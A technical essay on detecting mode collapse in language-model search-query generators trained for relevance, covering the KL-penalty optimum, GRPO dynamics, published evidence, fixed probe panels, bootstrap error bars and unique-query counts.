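# Diversity metrics as early warnings of mode collapse in generated search queries

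## What a query generator is and why optimisation narrows it

A query generator is a language model that turns an input, such as a user profile, a product, a category name or a typed request, into one or more search queries. Search engines use query generators to suggest what a user might look for next and to rewrite requests that retrieve poor results. Engineers usually start with a general-purpose language model and train it further to make its queries, or the results they retrieve, more relevant. This training often increases relevance, but it can also leave the model repeating a handful of high-scoring queries where it once produced dozens. Machine-learning researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

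An online shop might sell 50,000 sports and household products in a few hundred categories. These products make up its catalogue, the full set of items that a search can return. The shop's query generator writes queries for each category. For running shoes, it might write "waterproof trail shoes", "cushioned shoes for marathon training" or "wide fit running shoes men". A retriever matches each query against the catalogue and returns the top k items, say k = 20, which the shop puts on the category page. Some retrievers match keywords. Others use embeddings, which are vectors (long lists of numbers) that a text encoder produces from each query and product description. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, so the retriever returns the products whose vectors are nearest to the query's.

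Training pushes up the relevance score. The shop could take this score from a judge model that grades how well a query suits its category, from a model that predicts clicks, or from the retrieved products themselves. *Rec-R1* (Lin, Wang and Qian, 2025) uses the retrieved products. Its model rewrites a shopper's request, a fixed retriever searches with the rewrite, and the reward is NDCG@100, which rises as relevant products move towards the top of the first hundred results. On video-game searches from a public shopping dataset, a keyword retriever scored 12.44 with the shoppers' own words, 19.63 with rewrites from the model before training and 33.89 with rewrites from the trained model. Gains of that size explain why people train query generators this way. But *Rec-R1*'s objective includes only expected retrieval performance, so a model with one good rewrite per request would get the same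 reward as a model with twenty equally good ones.

Lin and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, in which a scorer gives each output a reward and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for the same input, often eight or sixteen, and compares each reward with the group's average. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses a pair of outputs for each input, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts probability from the rejected output towards the preferred one. In *From Prompting to Alignment*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a query recommender at Baidu with repeated rounds of DPO, using a click predictor to pick the pairs.

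Training of this type commonly includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty equals β times the generator's KL divergence from the reference model, which is the generator before this stage of training. The larger β is, the closer the generator stays to its old behaviour and the less the relevance score changes it.

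### One query for one input, or one query for every input

Mode collapse occurs when a query generator concentrates its output on a small part of the valid queries it could produce. The definition is limited to valid queries because eliminating nonsensical ones also narrows the output, but is desirable.

Collapse takes two forms. In within-input collapse, one input keeps producing the same query. For example, the shop asks for running-shoe queries a hundred times and gets "best cushioned running shoes" ninety-five times. In across-input collapse, many inputs produce the same generic query, so running shoes, tents and kitchen knives all get "top rated products on sale". A person who tries the generator on two or three categories may well notice neither. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* makes the general point that users can see the loss of variety only across a whole body of outputs,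 so they miss it in casual use.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separated the two forms with a standard identity from information theory. They studied the reasoning text of AI agents, but the identity applies equally to queries. Write X for the category and Q for the query:

H(Q) = I(X;Q) + H(Q|X)

H(Q) is the entropy of all queries pooled together, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over them. H(Q|X) is the average entropy of the queries for a fixed category, so it measures within-input diversity. I(X;Q), the mutual information, measures how strongly the query depends on the category. If an entropy is computed with natural logarithms, raising e to its power gives an effective number, which is the number of equally frequent queries that would have the same entropy.

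An example shows why the split is useful. Suppose the shop has ten categories. Generator A writes one fixed query per category, all ten different. Generator B picks at random from the same ten queries, whatever the category. Pooled over the shop, both have an effective number of 10, but within a single category A has an effective number of 1 and B has 10. Anyone who monitors only the variety within each category will therefore judge B healthy, although it ignores its input. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. A generator that writes a single query for the entire shop fails in both ways.

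To estimate input dependence, they computed the probability of each piece of text under every input in the batch and checked whether its true source gave the highest. With 64 inputs and complete template collapse, the true source would rank first 1.56% of the time by chance. Across their training runs, the best of these measures had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. These correlations are modest and concern agents' reasoning, but they suggest that entropy for a fixed input can mislead when used alone.

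The form this narrowing takes probably depends on the scorer. A reward computed from the retrieved products, as in Rec-R1, is low for a generic query such as "top rated products on sale", because the query retrieves few of the shoes that a runner wanted. A judge model that checks only whether a query is reasonable for a category might approve the same bland phrase several hundred times.

### The best solution under a KL penalty

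Narrowing needs no bug and no badly tuned optimiser. It follows from the objective, and the derivation takes a few lines.

Fix one category. Let r(q) be the relevance score of query q, π_ref(q) the probability that the reference model gives it, and π(q) the probability that the trained generator gives it. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(q)·r(q) − β·Σ π(q)·log[π(q)/π_ref(q)]

where both sums run over all queries and the probabilities π(q) must add up to 1. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(q) to zero:

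r(q) − β·log[π(q)/π_ref(q)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(q) gives

π*(q) = π_ref(q)·exp(r(q)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because J is strictly concave, there is no other maximum. The formula is well known. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used it to ask whether the best possible solution is a diverse one, and they did so by dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another:

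π*(q₁)/π*(q₂) = [π_ref(q₁)/π_ref(q₂)]·exp([r(q₁) − r(q₂)]/β)

The constant Z cancels, leaving an exponential, so a modest difference in score becomes a large difference in probability when β is small.

Suppose the shop's reference model writes ten queries for running shoes, each with probability 10%. One scores 1.0 and the other nine score 0.8. The gap is 0.2, so at β = 0.05 the best query becomes exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as any one of the others. It takes 54.6/(54.6 + 9), about 86%, of the probability. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

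| β | Share of the best query | Share of each other query | Mean relevance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 0.82 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 8.5% | 0.85 | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 6.1% | 0.89 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 1.6% | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| 0.02 | 99.96% | 0.005% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

At β = 0.05, mean relevance has risen from 0.82 to about 0.97, but the effective number of queries has dropped from 10 to about 2. A team that tracks only relevance would see the gain and miss the drop. If the nine queries scored at 0.8 really are worse, the shop has gained something. If they are good queries for different kinds of runner, the shop has lost most of its range of queries because the judge happens to score one phrasing a little higher.

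Most of the change happens between β = 0.2, where the generator is almost as varied as before, and β = 0.05, where it has lost nearly all of that variety. Only the ratio of the score gap to β enters the formula, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. If the same judge scored from 0 to 100 and β stayed at 0.05, the exponent would rise from 4 to 400. With β = 0.01, even a difference of 0.05, which a second judge might easily reverse, makes one query about 150 times as likely as another. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which β is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, and a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

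When two queries score equally, r(q₁) = r(q₂), the exponential equals 1 and they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If the reference model wrote "running shoes" fifty times as often as "wide fit running shoes men", and the judge gives both full marks, the best solution still has them at fifty to one for every value of the penalty β, however low.

When the rarer query scores higher, which of the two is more likely after optimisation depends on β. Suppose the reference model writes "running shoes" 20% of the time and "wide fit trail shoes" 2% of the time, with scores of 0.9 and 1.0. They become equally likely at β = 0.1/log(10), about 0.043, and the generic query is more likely until β falls below that value. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed the same kind of switch in a simulation, where the formula predicted it at about β = 0.132 and it occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

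*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper about models that grade steps of reasoning, uses the same closed form to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that the best solution gives every option some probability, provided that the reference model does, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse to a few outputs. The proof is correct, and no entry in the table is zero. But at β = 0.02 each of the nine weaker queries appears about once in 22,000 samples, so a shop that draws a few dozen queries per category will almost never see one. The disagreement is over what counts as collapse, and for anyone who has to fill a category page, what matters is which queries appear in a sample of realistic size.

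### What training on samples adds

The formula describes where training would end if it reached the best solution exactly. Real training takes a finite number of steps and uses only the queries that the generator happens to sample, and both limits affect the result.

Outputs that the model already favours come up more often, so they collect more of the reinforcement. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for a stripped-down learner that picks one output from a list and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward, with no KL penalty. Let p_i be the probability of output i, and let its advantage a_i be its reward minus the current average reward. Then

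d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Each output's own probability multiplies its update. In the ten-query example, the log-ratio between the best query and any other starts to grow at a rate of 0.02. By the time the best query holds half of the probability, the rate is about 0.056, nearly three times as fast, although no score has changed. (It slows again later, as the average reward catches up with the best query.)

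The same multiplier separates queries that the scorer rates equally. Suppose two queries both score 1.0, one with probability 12% and the other with 8%, and the remaining 80% goes to queries that score 0.8. The average is 0.84, so both have an advantage of 0.16, and the gap between them widens at a rate of 0.16 × (0.12 − 0.08) = 0.0064. A small initial lead therefore grows without any difference in score. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable on these grounds, and their derivation supports the claim for pure expected reward. When β is above zero, the objective changes, and at its optimum the two queries keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. The shop would have to measure how closely a particular run follows either account.

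GRPO adds an effect of its own. In the version that Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, used, the advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If all eight queries in a group are identical, a deterministic scorer gives them identical scores, so every numerator is zero and the relevance score contributes no gradient. Such groups become common as collapse proceeds. When the generator produces the best query 86% of the time, about three groups in ten consist of eight copies of it, and at 99% more than nine in ten do. From then on, the relevance score does little to narrow the output further. It also does little to help the generator recover, because a query that is never sampled never receives a score.

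Only the regularisation is left in those groups, namely the KL penalty and, in some set-ups, an entropy bonus. Wang and colleagues sorted training inputs into six equal-sized bins by how much the reward varied within each input. The gradient from the task reward shrank as the variation shrank, while the gradient from the regularisation stayed about the same size. They argue that updates on low-variation inputs therefore wear away the differences between inputs and produce template collapse. The argument is persuasive for an entropy bonus, which does not depend on the input. It looks weaker for the KL penalty, because the reference model's output does depend on the input, and a pull towards it should restore some of that dependence.

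Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can reinforce the best query just as strongly for a trivial lead as for a substantial one. If one query scores 1.0 and seven score 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.066 and the best query's advantage is about 2.6. If the other seven score 0.98 instead, the standard deviation shrinks tenfold, but the advantage is still about 2.6. In the first group, the division also makes a nominal β of 0.05 equivalent to about 0.003 against the raw scores. The table above may therefore understate how far GRPO would narrow the same ten queries.

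### Evidence from trained models

The early systematic evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They compared the RLHF version with the model it started from, which had only learned to imitate example summaries. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They measured within-input diversity as the average variety within each set of 16, and across-input diversity as the variety among the first summaries of all 500 posts.

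RLHF greatly reduced within-input diversity, measured by the number of distinct word sequences and the distance between embeddings. It reduced across-input diversity only slightly. Kirk and colleagues also kept the starting model and used the reward model to choose the best of 16 samples. Across-input diversity was then about as high as before or higher, so the reward model's scoring cannot fully explain the drop under RLHF.

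Kirk and colleagues also used a third measure, which counts contradictions and entailments between outputs, and it showed no meaningful difference between the models. Their initial tests on instruction-following showed none either, possibly because the metrics suit short texts. When they raised β from 0.01 to 1.0, within-input diversity fell. The closed-form solution implies the reverse, since a stronger penalty should keep the generator closer to its more varied reference model. They do not resolve this discrepancy. One possible reason is that the formula describes only the optimum and their runs stopped short of it. Whatever the reason, a shop cannot assume that a high β will preserve the variety of its queries.

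Song, Kempe and Munos tracked models during training instead of comparing them before and after. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition-style mathematics, and kept a running count of the different final answers each model gave to each training question. They also drew the same number of samples from the same models before this training. The models in training solved questions faster at first, then slowed, and ended up with fewer questions solved and fewer distinct answers than the untrained models.

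The model also produced fewer distinct answers to questions it had so far always answered wrongly, even though all rewards in a group are equal on such questions and the task gradient is therefore zero. Song and colleagues attribute this to transfer from solved questions, where the model learned to concentrate on fewer answers. All of the questions share one set of weights, as all of the shop's categories would. If the same thing happens with queries, heavy training on running shoes could narrow the queries for garden tools, even while the relevance score for garden tools provides no gradient.

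Later work has found the same split between average performance and range. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that when developers train models on problems with checkable answers, the success rate of a single attempt improves, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds often gets worse. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces when this happened in a mathematics model trained for 20 passes over its data, with eight samples per problem. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the model's success rate on the training problems climbed from 68.7% to 77.1%, so the training reward would have shown steady progress. Over the same period, single-attempt accuracy stayed near 72% on one held-out test and went from 37.3% to 37.7% on two harder tests. On those harder tests, the share of problems solved in at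 least one of 256 attempts dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

None of these models wrote search queries. A model that stops producing wrong answers to a competition problem may lose little on a single attempt, because the problem has only one correct answer. A shop category has many correct queries, and the shop wants to show products from all of them. Query generators are trained with the same algorithms, small groups and shared weights, so the mechanism should carry over, but the size of its effect on them is an open question.

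The Baidu system gives more direct but less precise evidence. Min and colleagues chose the preferred lists of queries for DPO by predicted clicks and found that the winning lists often contained similar or even identical queries. For a panel on which users can click several suggestions, the score was the probability of at least one click. Repeating a query that is likely to be clicked can raise this score. If clicks are independent, three copies of a query with a 30% chance of a click score 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, whereas one copy plus two different queries at 20% each score about 55%. The click predictor took the preceding queries in the list as input, so it could have learned that duplicates attract fewer clicks, but the overlap still appeared. This repetition was in the training examples before DPO had changed any weights, and Min and colleagues used a larger language model to filter it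 out. The fine-tuned query expander in LEAPS, a system at the Chinese online marketplace Taobao, also produced redundant rewrites.

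## Drawing samples that can be compared between checkpoints

To see the effect of training alone, the shop has to change only the model's weights between measurements. Otherwise, if one checkpoint produces less varied running-shoe queries than the one before it, the generator may have narrowed, or the cause may be different inputs, a lower sampling temperature, or a filter that removed more queries.

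### A fixed panel of inputs

The shop first chooses a probe panel, a fixed set of inputs grouped by category, and samples queries for each input at every checkpoint. Suppose each input pairs a category with a short shopper profile, such as "running shoes, trains for marathons, wide feet". A panel of 40 categories with 10 profiles each has 400 inputs, so sampling 16 queries per input gives 6,400 queries per checkpoint.

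The shop draws the same number of these inputs from each category. If it drew them in proportion to traffic, running shoes might take up a tenth of the panel and fencing masks might not appear at all. Because the numbers are equal, the shop has to weight each category by its traffic when it computes a shop-wide average. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used the same design to check an automated grader, dividing a fixed number of checks evenly among groups so that each group's estimate would be about equally precise.

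Rare categories are worth the extra sampling because their queries may lose variety first. Hasani, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations*, describe a system at the grocery marketplace Instacart and warn that fine-tuning can make a model overuse frequent themes and keywords at the expense of niche interests. The panel should also include some categories that the shop leaves out of training, since Song and colleagues found that the loss of variety spreads to questions where the reward gives no signal.

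Queries can also be grouped by popularity. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth et al., 2025) grouped them by interest and search volume. With 2,000 queries, this cut the standard deviation of the relevance metric from 0.184 to 0.096, because differences between groups no longer added noise. The gain for a diversity metric could be larger or smaller. The paper also divided the sample among groups to minimise the error of the overall average, which is a poor choice for tracking each category separately.

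### Fixed settings and stored queries

Sampling settings affect diversity directly. A sampler with temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a low temperature favours tokens that were already likely. A nucleus cut-off of p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest.

Treating each of the ten running-shoe queries in the earlier table as a single token gives a rough idea of the effect. At β = 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raises the best query's share from 45% to 76% and reduces the effective number from 6.7 to 3.0, even though the weights are the same. A nucleus cut-off of 0.95 keeps all ten queries for the reference model but only seven at β = 0.05. The numbers would differ for real queries, which have several tokens, but a change in sampling settings can easily look like collapse.

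Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open family of language models. They drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a cut-off of 0.95 for every checkpoint, even though the recommended temperature for the untuned base model is 1.0. The natural choice for the shop is the settings its live site uses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier measurements, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between questions. In his example of a true-or-false test, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot remove.

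The prompt has to stay fixed as well. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked language models for travellers' preferences over 300 airports. When they changed details such as the traveller's profile or the season, the answers shifted by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.13 to 0.33, where 0 means identical distributions. If the shop revises its prompt mid-run, it should resample the old checkpoints with the new prompt. The number of queries per input must also stay fixed, because a larger sample will usually contain more distinct queries.

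For each query, the shop should store the raw text, input, category, checkpoint, relevance score, random seed and every sampling setting, including defaults. Storing only a diversity figure is not enough, because the shop may later need the raw queries to merge spelling variants differently, switch to another text encoder or have an independent judge score old checkpoints. At 6,400 short queries per checkpoint, storage costs almost nothing.

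### Why training batches are a poor sample

Training already produces thousands of queries, but comparing their diversity between checkpoints can mislead because each batch contains different inputs. A batch with many kitchen categories may produce more varied queries than one with many shoe categories, even if the model hasn't changed.

Engineers often raise the temperature during training so that the generator explores more. In the ten-query example at β = 0.05, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 instead of 1.0 raises the effective number from 2.1 to 4.5. A shop that measures variety on training samples drawn at 1.5 but serves queries at 1.0 would overestimate the variety on its site by a factor of about two. Some training code also discards groups in which every output earned the same reward. This is sensible for training, but it removes many of the inputs for which the generator repeats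 a single query.

Batch statistics require no extra generations and are still useful as a rough check between checkpoints. I would not set an alarm on them, and there is little reason to, since the panel needs only 6,400 short generations.

### Before and after the filter

Many systems clean up a generator's output before anyone sees it. In Hasani and colleagues' system, one language model writes a list of themes for each shopper, such as "Functional hydration, lower sugar". A second model turns each theme into search keywords, choosing from candidates retrieved from a list of 300,000 terms. The system then embeds each theme and removes themes that are too similar to others for the same shopper. Finally, a smaller model removes sections of the page whose products do not fit the theme. In a live experiment where an untuned large model wrote both themes and keywords, shoppers added 2.7% more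 items to their carts per page view.

Hasani and colleagues do not report a collapse, but their design shows where one could go unnoticed. Suppose the sports shop's generator writes 40 queries for a page, a filter removes duplicates and the page shows the first eight that remain:

| Checkpoint | Different queries among the 40 | Queries on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 25 | 8 |
| Middle | 9 | 8 |
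| Late | 5 | 5 |

By the middle checkpoint the generator has lost almost two-thirds of its variety, but the page looks the same as before. The shop should therefore measure the raw output to track the generator, and measure again after each filter to track what shoppers get. The share of queries that the filter removes is also a useful signal, since here it rises from 38% to 78% before the page loses any queries. Many systems could already log it.

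A filter that works on one shopper at a time, as Instacart's does, can hide only within-input repetition. If every shopper receives the same eight themes, the filter keeps them all because no theme is duplicated within a page.

When a theme model feeds a keyword model, less varied themes will make the keyword model look collapsed even if it hasn't changed. To test the keyword model separately, engineers can save one set of themes and use it as the input at every checkpoint.

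### What to compare with

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one reveals a sudden drop but not a slow decline. If a generator loses 3% of its remaining variety at each of 30 checkpoints, no single drop looks alarming, but the generator ends with 40% of its original variety.

Comparing checkpoints with the reference model reveals the slow decline because the reference stays fixed, but the reference may already have collapsed. Karouzos and colleagues tracked one line of Olmo 3 models through three training stages and measured the average distance between embeddings of outputs for the same prompt. Training the model to imitate example outputs removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Preference training removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%. A team that used the model from just before reinforcement learning as its reference would have reported a small improvement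 in a model that had only 38% of the base model's diversity.

A raw comparison with the reference model also counts the loss of bad queries as lost diversity. On programming and other tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues recomputed diversity among correct outputs only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, but on one programming test less than 10% did, so nearly all of the variety lost on that test had come from incorrect outputs. A shop can make a similar correction by having an independent judge remove poor queries from both samples before comparing them.

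Real user queries are the most direct target for a generator that is supposed to write what shoppers would type. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) treats observed human queries as the reference against which researchers must validate a query generator. They also show that a generator can be too varied. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 generated questions for a university chatbot with 322 questions from students. The students concentrated on a few topics: the Gini coefficient of their questions over categories, which is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when one category takes everything, was 0.59, against 0.37 for the generated set. The gap did not come from the difference in sample size, since generated samples as small as the students' set of 165 answerable questions had almost the same mix of categories as the full set. (Their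 count of source pages, 165 against 53, is harder to interpret, because it does compare samples of very different sizes.)

The source of the human queries can affect how generators rank against them. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026), a study at the car marketplace Autotrader, ranked nine ways of prompting a generator by how closely the results matched each of three sets of human queries: live traffic, queries that annotators wrote freely, and queries that annotators wrote after reading a description of a buyer. The rankings from live traffic and free writing almost agreed, with a Kendall correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The correlation between the rankings from live traffic and the description-based queries was only 0.50. Nearly half of the live queries had one or two words, compared with 0.4% of all the annotators'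 queries. The shop should take its target from its own search logs if it can.

Whether the model should imitate the search logs depends on what its queries are for. If they are meant to predict the next search, they should be as concentrated as real traffic. If they are meant to lead shoppers to products that few people look for, the logs are too narrow a target, and the reference model's valid queries are probably a better one.

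### Diversity above and below the target

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured models against explicit human targets, in a study from September 2026. Their measure is the collision probability C, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. If response a has probability p(a), then

C = Σ p(a)²  and  R = C(model) / C(target)

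R = 1 means that the model repeats itself as often as the target does. Values above 1 indicate mode collapse, and values below 1 indicate too much variety, or over-dispersion. 1/C is the number of equally likely responses that would collide equally often. It resembles the effective number but gives more weight to common responses. When R = 2, 1/C is half as large for the model as for the target. The share of matching pairs in a sample of m responses estimates C. It equals Σ m_a(m_a − 1) / [m(m − 1)], where m_a is the number of times response a appears. If 16 queries consist of one query ten times, another four times and a third twice, the estimate is 104/240, or about 0.43.

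Skobelev and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They gave each model a demographic profile and a survey question, then compared its answer probabilities with the answers of at least 60 real people who fit the profile. Three models had median R values between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth's were close to the target, at 0.99 to 1.10. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, every model's median was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

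They also compared model-written programs with accepted human solutions from CodeNet, a collection of programming problems. Complete programs are rarely identical, so they replaced exact matches with a similarity score based on program structure. Before fine-tuning, the median R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models below 1 and two above. On problems they could score both before and after, fine-tuning brought all four models closer to 1, with medians between 0.92 and 1.00.

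The evidence for over-dispersion is weaker than the evidence for collapse. The two models with R clearly below 1 were the ones whose programs often failed to parse, and the analysis leaves out those failures. Only 13.5% of one model's programs parsed before fine-tuning. Skobelev and colleagues also acknowledge that default decoding settings differed between models and that they did not fully log them. They fine-tuned on samples from the human target. A query generator that learns from a relevance score has no such target, so there is no reason to expect more training to bring it back to R = 1.

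Even so, the shop can use R to tell collapse from correction. If the reference model has R = 0.7 against real shoppers' queries and a later checkpoint has R = 0.95, effective choices have dropped by 26%, but the generator is now closer to the target. The same drop from R = 1 would be collapse, because it would raise R to 1.36. R compares only amounts of repetition, so a generator could have R = 1 and still write the wrong queries.

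### Error bars from resampling inputs

Suppose the average effective number per input falls from 6.1 to 5.6 between two checkpoints. To judge whether this could be chance, the shop can use a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing repeatedly from the data it already has:

1. For each input, compute the effective number at both checkpoints and subtract.
2. From each category's ten inputs, draw ten at random with replacement.
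3. Average the 400 differences drawn, weighting categories by traffic if the result is meant for the whole shop.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

Using the same inputs at both checkpoints narrows the interval, because inputs that produce varied queries at one checkpoint tend to do so at the next. As Miller shows for test scores, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·SE_A·SE_B·r), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors at the two checkpoints and r is the correlation between their per-input scores. With equal standard errors and r = 0.5, using the same inputs halves the variance of the difference.

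The 6,400 queries should be resampled by input rather than individually, because queries for one input share its topic and difficulty and so are not independent. For an average score such as relevance, the variance is multiplied by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of queries per input and ρ is the correlation between scores within an input. With n = 16 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 5.5. The 6,400 queries carry as much information as about 1,160 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.3 times what a query-level calculation would give. Miller found a ratio of 3.05 on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups for this reason.

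Bootstrap resampling creates repetition, which distorts diversity measures. Drawing 16 queries with replacement from 16 different ones yields only about 10 different queries on average. Keeping each input's 16 queries together avoids this for within-input measures. For across-input measures, an input drawn twice would still look like repetition, so it is safer to leave out a few inputs at a time than to duplicate them.

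The interval for a single category is based on only ten inputs. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for this kind of error estimate and reports that, with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. The shop can add inputs to the categories it cares about most, or pool similar rare categories. Generating more queries per input would help less, because it does not reduce the differences between inputs. If the 40 categories are a sample from several hundred, a claim about the whole shop also requires resampling categories.

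## Counting unique queries in each category

The simplest test for collapse is to count how many different queries the generator writes for each category. The shop doesn't need a second model for this, and anyone who doubts a count can check it by reading the queries. The hard part is deciding when two queries are the same and how many to sample.

### From raw text to a count

Two queries that differ only in a capital letter are the same query to a shopper, so the shop normalises the text before counting. Suppose eight samples for running shoes are "Waterproof trail shoes", "waterproof trail shoes", the same three words with a double space, "trail shoes waterproof", "waterproof trail shoe", "wide fit running shoes", "running shoes wide fit" and "cushioned marathon shoes". As raw text, all eight are different. Normalising them one step at a time leaves three:

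| Step | Different queries left |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 8 |
| Convert to lower case | 7 |
| Remove extra spaces | 6 |
| Sort the words alphabetically | 4 |
| Reduce words to their stems ("shoes" to "shoe") | 3 |

The first two steps are safe, but the others can merge queries that mean different things. Sorting the words merges "oil lamp" with "lamp oil", which are different products, and a crude stemmer might merge "trainers" with "training". The right choice depends on the retriever. If a keyword retriever ignores word order, both orders return the same products and sorting loses nothing, but an embedding retriever may return different products. The shop has to apply the same rules to every checkpoint.

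The panel has ten shopper profiles per category and 16 queries per profile. The first count is the average number of unique queries among a profile's 16, and the second is the number among all 160 in the category. If each profile repeats a single query and no two profiles share one, the first count is 1 and the second is 10.

Dividing the count by the number of samples gives a ratio between 0 and 1. The ratio is easy to read but only comparable when the number of samples is the same. For example, the reference model from the earlier example, which writes ten running-shoe queries with equal probability, produces on average 8.8 different queries in 20 samples, a ratio of 0.44, and 10 in 200 samples, a ratio of 0.05.

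Ecologists know this problem well from counting species in samples of animals or plants. *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity* (Gotelli, Chao and Colwell, 2024) warns that dividing the number of species by the sample size seriously distorts comparisons and grossly overestimates the richness of small samples.

### Why the shop-wide total misleads

Suppose each of the 40 categories yields 60 different queries and no two categories share any, so the total for the panel is 2,400. Training then cuts running shoes from 60 queries to 3. The total falls to 2,343, a drop of 2.4%. If the other 39 categories gain an average of 1.5 queries each, which could easily happen by chance, the total doesn't fall. The average per category has the same flaw, since it is the total divided by 40.

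The shop should therefore track each category separately. Dividing each count by the reference model's count for the same category makes broad and narrow categories comparable. Fencing masks may have only a dozen sensible queries, so a count of 10 is healthy for that category but alarming for running shoes.

The panel total helps detect across-input collapse. If all 40 categories draw on the same 60 queries, each category still has a count of 60, but the panel total is 60 instead of 2,400. Dividing the panel total by the sum of the category counts gives 1 when the categories have no queries in common and 1/40 when they all have the same queries.

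### How a large sample delays the warning

It seems natural to sample as many queries as possible. For a plain count, though, a larger sample can hide the collapse.

Let p be the probability that the generator writes a particular query in one sample. The probability that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected number of different queries is the sum of these probabilities:

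E[unique queries] = Σ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The sum runs over every query the generator could write. Each query drawn leaves fewer places in the sample for the others, so their appearances are not independent, but the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. *On species richness and rarefaction* (Shimadzu, 2018) derives the same formula for species.

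At β = 0.05 in the ten-query example, the best query has a probability of 85.8% and each of the other nine has 1.57%. In 200 samples, the best query is certain to appear for all practical purposes, and each of the others appears with probability 1 − 0.9843²⁰⁰, or about 0.958. The expected count is 1 + 9 × 0.958, or about 9.6. In 20 samples, each of the others appears with probability 0.272, and the expected count is about 3.4. Repeating the calculation for the other values of β gives:

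| β | Expected count, 20 samples | Expected count, 200 samples | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 3.4 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With 200 samples, the count barely changes until nearly all of the variety is gone, and then it drops from 9.6 to 1.1. Random variation also obscures the early decline. At β = 0.05, the count is only 0.4 below the reference model's, while the standard deviation of a single count is about 0.6. With 20 samples, the count falls by 5.3 and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so a single count would usually be enough to detect the decline.

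This is because a rare query counts as much as a common one once it has appeared. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so a query has about a 95% chance of appearing when np = 3. With 200 samples, np reaches 3 at p = 1.5%, so each of the nine weaker queries can fall from 10% to nearly 1.5% with little effect on the count. With 20 samples, it reaches 3 at p = 15%, which is above their starting 10%, so the count responds as soon as the queries become rarer. Roughly, the count is most sensitive to a query's probability when the number of samples is near 1/p.

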